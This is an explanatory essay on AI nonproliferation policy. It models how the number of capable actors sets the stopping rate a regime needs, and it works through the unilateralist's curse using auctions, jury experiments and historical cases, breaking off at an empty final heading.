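# How the number of capable actors determines what AI nonproliferation must achieve

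## How the number of capable actors sets what a regime must stop

A nonproliferation regime is the set of laws, agreements, controls and inspections that governments use to try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading or being used. The best-known example concerns nuclear weapons. Nearly every state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that the work there is peaceful, and groups of supplier countries keep common lists of goods whose export they control. A 2004 United Nations resolution extended the effort to terrorists and other non-state actors by calling on every state to outlaw the spread of such weapons to them.

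AI has only the beginnings of a similar regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes institutions modeled on nuclear ones, says a de facto regime for advanced AI chips began with the export controls of October 2022. Chips are still the usual target, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also discusses keeping models, algorithms and data from bad actors.

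The number of failures a regime can tolerate depends on how many actors it must deal with, and for AI that number varies enormously with what one counts.

### Who counts as a capable actor

A capable actor is a state, company, group or person able to build or use AI that could cause a catastrophe. The narrowest definition covers only frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put their number in the United States at five to ten firms. A wider definition includes everyone who can modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that anyone can download and alter such a model. Some of these models need specialised hardware, but others run on a personal device. The widest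 definition also includes people who only use a capable model, often through a company's own service, where the company can at least filter requests and close accounts.

Which of these populations matters depends on the catastrophe. If the fear is that a developer loses control of a new and more powerful system, only developers count. If the fear is that a model helps somebody make a pathogen, some users count too. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) models how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. He counts only actors with the "full stack", meaning they can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. If the pathogen takes a laboratory to make, a person with a helpful model and no laboratory is not yet a capable actor.

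The number of capable actors also changes over time. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox at home. Few actors reach the frontier because it stays expensive, but a fixed capability gets cheaper after it first appears, so more actors reach it each year even if nobody new reaches the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect.

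Most capable actors presumably want to avoid a catastrophe and take reasonable care to do so, although even they can misjudge. The dangerous ones are either reckless, meaning they don't want a catastrophe but take too little care to avoid it, or malicious, meaning they want to cause mass harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) refers to the same two kinds when it warns of proliferation to "rogue or incautious actors", and Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly distinguish misuse from accidents. The difference matters for policy because a reckless company may respond to safety rules, fines or better information, while a malicious actor will look for a way around them.

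### The arithmetic

The simplest model of the risk needs four quantities. N is the number of capable actors. The dangerous share, r, is the fraction of them who are reckless or malicious. The yearly chance that a dangerous actor causes a catastrophe if nobody interferes is a. The stopping rate, k, is the fraction of otherwise successful dangerous attempts that the regime prevents, and the rest, 1 − k, is the leakage. ("Attempt" has to cover a reckless actor's accident in the making as well as a malicious actor's plot.) The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

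N × r × a × (1 − k)

This number can exceed one, so it is not itself a probability. If catastrophes occur independently of one another, the chance that a year passes without any is exp(−expected number), and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−N × r × a × (1 − k))

When the expected number of events is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one event. An expected number of 0.01, for example, gives a chance of 0.995 per cent. The difference grows as the expected number rises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which applies the same conversion to the loss of human control over AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 per month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, which gives a chance of catastrophe of about 11 per cent.

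Sotos's model is similar. It has E entities, each with a yearly probability P of ending civilization, and the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. P combines r, a and the leakage into one figure. The median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years, so doubling the number of actors halves it. Sotos counts two entities for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival of a thousand years, each can have a yearly chance of no more than 0.035 per cent. As a proxy for biotechnology, Sotos counted almost 180,000 people in the medical literature who had written five or more articles on genetic techniques within eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8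 years. With 2,755 such entities, it would be 251 years. These figures are not a forecast, because nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance and few of those people could really build such a plague, but they show that a large number of actors can make the total risk high even when each one's probability is tiny.

Now turn the question round and ask how good the regime must be. Suppose that one capable actor in ten is dangerous, and that a dangerous actor left alone has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Then r × a is 1 per cent. (With only five actors, r is best read as the chance that any one of them is dangerous.) Suppose also that society will tolerate a yearly risk of just under 1 per cent, which allows about 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, or one a century. The condition is

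N × 0.01 × (1 − k) ≤ 0.01

and the permitted leakage is simply 1/N.

| Capable actors (N) | Yearly risk with no regime | Permitted leakage | Required stopping rate | Yearly risk if the regime stops 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | none | 0.02% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | practically 100% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 63% |

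The required stopping rate rises with the number of actors because the allowance stays at one catastrophe a century while the attempts multiply. Five actors produce an attempt that would succeed if not stopped about once in twenty years, so a regime that stops four out of five meets the standard. Fifty actors produce one every two years, and the regime may miss one in fifty. Five thousand produce fifty a year, and it may miss one in five thousand. Each tenfold rise in N cuts the permitted leakage tenfold. Stopping rates of 98 and 99.98 per cent look similar, but a regime that stops 98 per cent of attempts is adequate for fifty actors and leaves a 63 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe with five thousand.

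For other values, the permitted leakage equals the tolerated number of catastrophes a year divided by N × r × a. Once that ratio reaches one, even a world with no regime meets the standard. In the example, this happens when there is only one actor. If r × a were 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would happen at about a hundred actors, and any effort to control twenty or thirty would provide more safety than the standard requires.

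A yearly risk of 1 per cent is not a very strict standard, since over a century it gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Limiting the risk over the whole century to 1 per cent would require leakage a hundred times smaller, and so a stopping rate of 99.8 per cent even with five actors.

A further difficulty is that a government may not be able to choose k freely, as the formula assumes. Toner argues that a regime becomes more invasive and less effective as it has to track more actors, events and materials. To illustrate this, Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. If that is right, the attainable stopping rate falls as the required rate rises. At some point the attainable rate drops below the required one, and nonproliferation alone can no longer meet the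 standard, whatever its budget.

### What a policy can change

A government can reduce risk by lowering the number of capable actors, the share of them that are dangerous, or the damage each catastrophe does, or by raising the stopping rate. The formula above gives only the expected number of catastrophes. Multiplying that number by the average damage per catastrophe gives the expected harm.

Export controls, security against model theft and restrictions on releasing weights all limit N, the number of capable actors. They work before anyone attempts harm and don't require knowing who is dangerous. But because they don't single out dangerous actors, they restrict everyone. Bernardi and colleagues give the example that removing virology from a model's knowledge may hinder a bioterrorist, but also a student or a scientist working on disease. They add that as training costs fall, controls at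 a fixed level of capability would apply to ever smaller developers and perhaps someday to individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

Screening, safety standards and the threat of punishment can reduce the dangerous share, and can help a good deal while there are few capable actors. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a technology that at first only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use. Closer vetting of job applicants there could make a real difference for some years. Such measures help much less when there are many capable actors. In the table's last row, halving r would cut the expected catastrophes in an uncontrolled world from fifty a year to twenty-five, but the chance of at least one would still be practically 100 per cent.

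Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, for technologies that make mass destruction easy. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and argues that halving their number might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive such a technology would be, so nobody knows whether it would take one of these people, a hundred or ten thousand to devastate civilization. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving their number covers only 0.3 of one power, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range. The result depends on this even spread, which Bostrom offers as a plausible starting point without supporting data.

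Monitoring, policing and controls on the materials for an attack raise the stopping rate, k. A single figure for k can mislead, because a regime rarely stops reckless and malicious actors equally well. Suppose reckless actors account for nine tenths of the unhindered risk and malicious actors for one tenth, and the regime stops 99 per cent of the reckless attempts but only half of the malicious ones. The overall stopping rate is then about 94 per cent. Malicious actors account for about 85 per cent of the remaining risk, and tightening the rules for everybody else would barely reduce it.

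The remaining factor is damage. Bernardi and colleagues trace the steps from developing a capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. They point out that society can still intervene at the late steps, for instance with spare capacity in critical infrastructure and plans for rapid repair. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), would put most of the effort into such resilience. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, and that AI has none as solid as enriched uranium. Resilience is valuable whether or not we know N. It can even reduce N, since, as Sotos notes, a good enough defence makes a weapon useless and its holders then stop counting as capable actors. But Sotos is doubtful about how often this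 will succeed against a pathogen, because defenders have to detect the attack, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that actors are independent, and the yearly risk can be very different if they are not. Suppose two regimes each face the table's five thousand actors and stop 98 per cent of attempts on average, so that both can expect one catastrophe a year. The first has a 2 per cent chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, which leaves a 63 per cent yearly risk. The second stops every attempt in ninety-eight years out of a hundred and none in the other two, perhaps because every actor learns the same way to defeat a safeguard. Its yearly risk is only 2 per cent, but a bad year brings about fifty catastrophes. Actors may also respond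 to each other directly, by imitating an attack, by holding back because they expect somebody else to act, or by cutting corners to stay ahead of a rival.

The table also keeps r × a at 1 per cent in every row, which assumes that the five-thousandth actor is like the fifth. There is no clear reason to expect this. The first organisations to reach a capability are likely to be rich, visible and easy to regulate, and later ones may not be. But a large group of hobbyists could just as well contain a smaller share of dangerous actors than a few companies in a race. N may also change over time. Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable entities grows by 1 per cent a year.

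Finally, the formula assumes that one successful attack is enough to cause catastrophe. That is reasonable for a pathogen that spreads by itself from a single release, but less so where each attack destroys one city or power grid and only an accumulation of them would amount to the catastrophe in question. If the regime lets through an average of one successful attack a year, and catastrophe requires three within a year instead of one, its probability drops from 63 per cent to 8. If an average of fifty a year get through, requiring three makes almost no difference.

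## Five well-meaning actors: the unilateralist's curse

Careful, well-meaning actors can still cause a catastrophe, because they sometimes misjudge what they are about to do. The formula leaves this out, so it gives zero expected catastrophes when the dangerous share is zero. If any one actor can act without the others' consent, the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable view of the action, and that view is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

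In one of their examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. That nation need not be selfish or careless. It may have studied the question as thoroughly as the others and made the largest error.

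### The model

Suppose N actors are considering an action whose true value to the world is V*. The value is the same whoever takes the action, and only one actor needs to take it. No actor can observe V* directly, so each relies on an estimate, which is V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

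If the action is harmful, V* is negative, and an actor refrains as long as their error is smaller than −V*. The probability of that is F(−V*). All N actors refrain with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that actors' errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an action's value is −1, its harm is about as large as a typical error, so a reasonable actor could easily mistake it for a good action. An action with a value of −3 is clearly bad, and only an actor whose error is at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction would take it.

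| Actors (N) | Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 74% |

When the harm is hard to see, the chance that at least one of five well-meaning actors will cause it is more than 50 per cent. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50 per cent at four actors, but the formula gives 49.9.) Five actors are quite safe when the harm is obvious, but a thousand are not.

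The group rarely misses a good action. If V* is +1, it does so only when all five actors wrongly decide not to act, which happens about once in ten thousand times. So although each actor is as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, the group leans heavily towards acting.

The 74 per cent in the last row depends on how often very large errors occur, which nobody knows for judgements about a new technology. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a wrongful action approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the action is worse than that maximum, in which case nobody ever takes it. If no actor could be wrong by more than two units, for example, a thousand actors would be as safe as one when V* is −3. They also mention that general pessimism among the actors can offset the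 curse until N grows too large. If every actor underrates the action by one unit, the risk at V* = −1 falls from 58 to 11 per cent for five actors, but for twenty it is 37 per cent.

These figures imply a required stopping rate. Suppose a regime must hold the chance of a given harmful action to 1 per cent, and stops each attempt with the same probability. At V* = −1, it must stop 98.7 per cent of attempts if there are five actors and 99.7 per cent if there are twenty. At V* = −3, five actors need no regime, but a thousand need one that stops 99.3 per cent. The stopping rate required for well-meaning actors therefore depends on both how many there are and how obvious the harm is.

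### Why the highest estimate matters

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where several bidders estimate what an item is worth and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has overpaid. With the errors assumed above, the highest error averages 1.16 among five bidders, 1.87 among twenty and 3.24 among a thousand. People do fall for the winner's curse in practice. In a laboratory bidding experiment by Holt and Sherman, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses, the average bid was 3.78, where fully rational bidders would have offered about 3. Unlike an overeager bidder, who loses their own money, an overeager unilateralist imposes the mistake on everyone.

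This may seem to conflict with the idea that crowds are wise, classically stated in the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). If both assumptions hold, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

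Both results can be true of the same people. If twenty-one actors each have a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful action and they vote on it, the majority is wrong about once in 8,000 times. If each is free to act alone, somebody takes the action 97 per cent of the time. Errors cancel in a vote because the result depends on the middle of the range of opinion, but when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most extreme opinion.

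### When actors make the same mistakes

The model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never talk to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. AI developers are an obvious example, since they read much of the same research and run many of the same tests.

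Suppose half the variance of each actor's error comes from evidence they all share and half from sources private to each, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. A single actor still goes wrong 16 per cent of the time at V* = −1. But the chance that at least one of twenty does is about 65 per cent, compared with 97 if the errors were independent. For five actors it is 41 per cent, compared with 58. When the shared evidence makes the action look worse than it is, all the actors are less likely to act. When it makes the action look better, several may want to act, but one is enough to cause the harm, so the others add no risk.

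Twenty actors with this correlation are about as dangerous as six independent ones. It takes a thousand of them to raise the risk to 96 per cent, roughly the risk from twenty independent actors. For the clearly bad action, a thousand correlated actors have a 17 per cent chance of a mistake, compared with 74 per cent for a thousand independent ones. The curse therefore depends more on the number of independent judgements than on the number of actors. Counting companies or countries will overstate the number of independent judgements if they all depend on the same few studies.

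But shared errors also make consulting the others less useful. Australia's rabbits may be an example. Bostrom and colleagues cite their introduction as a harmful unilateral action. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did so, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm. He was not the first to bring rabbits, though. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) combined historical records with genetic data from 187 rabbits. Settlers had been bringing rabbits to the mainland since 1788, but these were mostly domestic animals, and the populations died out or stayed local. Austin's shipment of twenty-four included wild rabbits, and their descendants spread across the continent.

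Anyone who took the previous seventy years as evidence would have concluded that rabbits were harmless. Austin's neighbours might well have voted for the release. The case also departs from the model because the value of the release depended on who carried it out and with which rabbits.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and discuss several ways to achieve it. Under this principle, actors who find that any one of them could act alone should become just reluctant enough that the group no longer acts too often. The table gives the results for five actors with independent errors, for a harmful action (V* = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V* = +1).

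| Rule | Harmful action taken | Beneficial action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | practically 100% |
| One designated actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only above a threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share their estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |

Sharing information works best where it is possible, but Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why it may not be. Communication takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous. Scientists deciding whether to publish a method for making a virus more transmissible can't safely send the method to others for their opinions.

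Actors can adopt a higher threshold for acting without communicating. An actor's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, and in that case the actor's estimate is probably the most optimistic. Experienced bidders offer less than an item seems to be worth for the same reason. Assuming that the values of possible actions are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Four actors who use it take an action worth −1 only 9 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent, and still take an action worth +1 94 per cent of the time.

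This requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be and that they are using the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this. Still, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* emphasises that the curse in its basic form applies only to actors who don't reason about one another at all.

A simple solution is to let one designated actor decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest actor may decide. The rule is absurd, but it reduces the risk to that of a single actor, because only one person can make the mistake. It gives no protection if that person has poor judgement, whereas a majority vote does, because one extreme opinion can't change the result by itself. The paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", means that actors under either rule can keep their own opinions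 as long as they follow the decision.

If the actors' errors are correlated at 0.5, a majority of five is wrong 11 per cent of the time instead of 3, and the average of their estimates is wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of 1. Adding more people never brings the risk below about 8 per cent, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. At that point, independent evidence would help more than another round of consultation.

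A regime that simply stops attempts needed a stopping rate of 98.7 per cent to hold the chance of the harmful action to 1 per cent with five actors. If it can't tell good actions from bad ones, the same regime lets a beneficial action through only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a vote. When the actors mean well, a better way of deciding therefore helps far more than a better way of stopping them, though a malicious actor would ignore the vote.

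A well-meaning actor who feels sure of being right might also ignore the vote. If one of the five acts on their own estimate whatever the result, the chance of the harmful action rises from 3 to 17 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether such an actor should get a vote, since the others would give up some freedom and this one would not. They also worry that a vote among capable actors will lean towards the enthusiasts, because those who judged the action harmful from the start may never have developed the ability to take it. Including everyone affected would correct for that, but the earlier version of the paper notes that outsiders can't judge a secret without learning it.

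Existing institutions can sometimes stop one actor from going ahead alone. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They were identifiable colleagues who were willing to wait, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

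Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, The Progressive, pieced the secret together and decided that the public would benefit from knowing it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against the article in March 1979, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". But the injunction covered only The Progressive, and newspapers printed letters that revealed the same information. The government gave up, and the article appeared that November.

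The writer, Howard Morland, maintained that the article drew only on unclassified sources. If so, anyone patient enough to assemble the published pieces could have revealed the secret, not just four actors, and the government was trying to control a much larger group than it had planned for. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publication did any harm, and *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, a letter to the editor from Western Washington University, states that there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of the article.

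### When any one actor can block

The curse also works in reverse. If an action needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic actor decides whether it happens, so good actions happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology. The goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

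The same calculation, with the sign reversed, applies when any one actor can block a beneficial action. If the action is worth +1 and each of five actors blocks it whenever their estimate is negative, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will block it. With twenty actors, the chance is 97 per cent. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, any of which can veto a resolution. Many vetoes no doubt serve national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues think that some may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. For example, when the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

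Requiring unanimous consent would prevent unilateral action, but it would also block many beneficial actions. With five actors, it would let an action worth −1 through in only one case in ten thousand, but it would stop an action worth +1 in 58 per cent of cases. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the possible harm is a catastrophe and the benefit is only a useful product. It is a bad one if the action is itself a safety measure, such as a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it. A regime might reasonably make dangerous releases hard to approve and protective measures hard to veto.

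Members who hold a veto can also correct for the curse themselves by blocking only what looks clearly harmful. With five members and the same assumptions as before, each would block only if their estimate were below about −1.13.

### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not at all clear that the world would be better off if people had always followed the principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. In the earlier version, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this embarrassing for their argument. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, though a vote that included the public might have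 come out differently.

Bostrom and colleagues have two main replies. First, the record may look better than it was, because people remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. This is plausible, but they don't count either group. Second, the curse may have done good by offsetting an opposite bias. If scholars were once far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act alone would have moved them closer to the right balance. That deference has weakened since the Enlightenment, at least in science, where careers now depend on being original and first. The curse would then have less to offset and would do more harm than it used to.

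(The earlier version adds that humanity may just have been lucky. Scientific innovation could be regarded as a single large bet in which many people took part, and a bet can pay off even if it was unwise.)

The second reply makes the dispute partly about a factual question, how strong the pressure to conform still is. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that it remains very strong. People defer to their group out of habit and loyalty, institutions punish dissenters or deny them money and promotion, and improvements are hard to find. The essay mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It concludes that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. It adds that where special caution is needed,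 as with weapons technology, the harms are well known and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

These examples don't carry over easily to catastrophic risks. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors could have stopped washing their hands. Petrov helped prevent a possibly irreversible action rather than start one. The claim that everyone understands the dangers of weapons technology is doubtful for a new technology, because the actors disagree about what the dangers are. One reader of the essay replied that unilateralism may be good "until it suddenly isn't". Another suggested that people should think for themselves but act together, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

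Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society already manages the curse in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless, since a market economy benefits from the few that succeed. In these cases one person's optimism does little damage, because someone else checks the result or the loss is small.

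Armstrong sees the curse as a serious concern in three situations: where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new. Institutions adapt to problems they have faced before, and they have had little practice with these situations. In 2016, Armstrong thought that future AI would combine all three.

Open-weight models now come close to that description. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release and have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release one. The decision therefore rests on each developer's own judgement, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes. Those judgements differ widely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while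 researchers and startups argue that broad access is essential. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) and signed by Amazon and AMD, among others, says that open-weight AI can spread opportunity and even mitigate risk.

Some of this reflects self-interest as well as honest error about the common good. Axios points out that companies with closed models stand to gain if governments scrutinise open ones, and companies that release or build on open models have interests too. The calculation can include such interests. If each of five developers privately gains half a unit from a release that harms the world by one unit, and adds that gain to its estimate of the public good, the chance that at least one of them releases the model rises from 58 to 84 per cent.

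## Whether actors allow for one another: theory and experiments

The unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues state it, affects actors who follow only their own estimates. A rational actor would also consider that its decision to act matters only if everyone else holds back. Suppose several scientists have made the same dangerous discovery and any of them could publish it. A scientist who favours publishing should ask whether publishing would still seem wise if all the others had decided against it.

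### What silence reveals

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post, works through this reasoning using the model of jury voting from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist forms an independent impression, favourable or unfavourable, which is right 75 per cent of the time. They all want the same outcome and consider wrongly publishing and wrongly staying silent equally bad.

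In the post's example, one of fifteen such actors has a favourable impression and believes that the other fourteen will follow their own impressions. If all fourteen stay silent, they must all have unfavourable ones. The actor's favourable impression cancels one of these, and each of the remaining thirteen triples the odds that publishing is bad. Those odds are then about 1.6 million to one, so the actor should stay silent.

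But the others can reason in the same way. If they all stay silent whatever they think, the actor learns nothing from their silence and should go back to trusting the favourable impression and publish. The others should then do the same, and the argument starts again.

It settles only if actors with a favourable impression publish some of the time. With fifteen actors, the right frequency is about 15 per cent. Each colleague's silence is then weak evidence, because even a colleague who liked the idea would usually have said nothing. One silence raises the odds against publication by only 8 per cent, but fourteen triple them, which exactly cancels the actor's own favourable impression. The actor is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

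The table gives the results for fifteen actors, with two other ways of deciding for comparison.

| How fifteen actors decide | Bad action taken | Good action missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 98.7% | practically never |
| Each reasons about the others, without communicating | 43% | 18% |
| One designated actor decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors do much better than naive ones, but still worse than one actor deciding for everybody. If good and bad actions are equally common, rational actors are wrong 30 per cent of the time, while a single decider would be wrong 25 per cent of the time. Letting one actor decide is also an equilibrium, but actors who can't communicate can't agree on who it should be.

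A larger group barely changes the risk from rational actors. As the number grows, their chance of taking a bad action levels off at about 42 per cent, while it approaches certainty for naive actors and zero for a majority vote. Rational actors do miss more good actions, from 11 per cent with three actors to 19 per cent in a very large group. A jury that must be unanimous to convict resembles a group that must be unanimous to hold back, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's best-known result is that a larger jury of this kind may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

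The results also depend on how much worse it is to act wrongly than to miss an opportunity, since this determines how sure each actor needs to be before acting. If each of the fifteen needs to be 70 per cent sure, they take a bad action only 12 per cent of the time but miss 67 per cent of the good ones. If each needs to be 80 per cent sure, they never act, even when all fifteen privately think they should, because no single impression is that reliable. Unless the actors talk to one another, reasoning about the others can therefore make the group safe only by making it miss most or all good opportunities.

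### Juries and auctions

People do sometimes reason like this. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, had groups of three or six people decide a problem like a jury's. When conviction required unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, which is like declining to act despite a favourable estimate. The group results fitted the theory less well. Groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, although the theory predicted the opposite. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, adds to evidence that people vote strategically but generally less than the theory predicts.

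Auctions give more reason to doubt that actors allow for one another. According to *Cursed Rationalizability*, the winner's curse persists in the laboratory even when stakes are high and bidders have moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Construction managers who bid for contracts in their work did no better than students. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a more encouraging 2003 study, which found that firms' bids in federal auctions were impressively rational.

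The two findings may be compatible, since regular bidders can learn from their losses. According to a 1989 study quoted in *Cursed Rationalizability*, the curse should be strongest in new markets where participants come and go. Frontier AI is closer to such a market than to an established auction.

Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, tried to find out which step of the reasoning people miss. Many participants understood that other people's actions reflect what those people know, but didn't think through the hypothetical case in which their own decision matters. A similar share didn't understand that others' actions reflect what they know. If the same is true of unilateral decisions, telling an actor that everyone else has examined a release and decided against it would help the first group, but the second would also need to hear the others' reasons.

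### A game with two boxes

The most direct evidence on the unilateralist's curse comes from Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and in others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could trigger an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

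One of the games, from the fifth experiment, used two boxes. Baldava reconstructs it in *Unilateralist*, a computer model from 2025. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player receives a private hint that points to one box and has a stated chance of being right, from 51 to 100 per cent. Players decide separately how reliable a hint for B must be before they act on it.

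Players should demand a more reliable hint when they are in a larger group, but they hardly did so. In Baldava's reconstruction, people in groups of three required about 76 per cent confidence when the reward was one cent, and each additional member raised that threshold by only 0.025 percentage points. The best threshold for a group rises much faster with group size. The table shows how often a group would open B when the reward is in A, calculated from the rules of the game and Baldava's figures, which are approximations fitted to the experimental data.

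| People in the group | Confidence people require | Best threshold | B wrongly opened, people's thresholds | B wrongly opened, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 21% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 54% | 10% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 5% |

Groups of three come close to the best result, apparently without allowing for one another, because the level of confidence that feels sufficient happens to be about right for three. Relying on that same level of confidence is disastrous in a group of forty.

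With the best threshold, larger groups make fewer mistakes in the box game, whereas the fifteen scientists' chance of a bad action stayed above 40 per cent. The results differ because hints in the box game vary in reliability. In a group of forty, somebody will probably receive a nearly conclusive hint, so everybody else can wait for that person. The scientists' impressions were never more than 75 per cent reliable. Which model is closer to AI depends on whether any developer can obtain nearly conclusive evidence that a new system is safe, and current methods for testing and monitoring AI systems are imperfect.

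### Fear of sole responsibility

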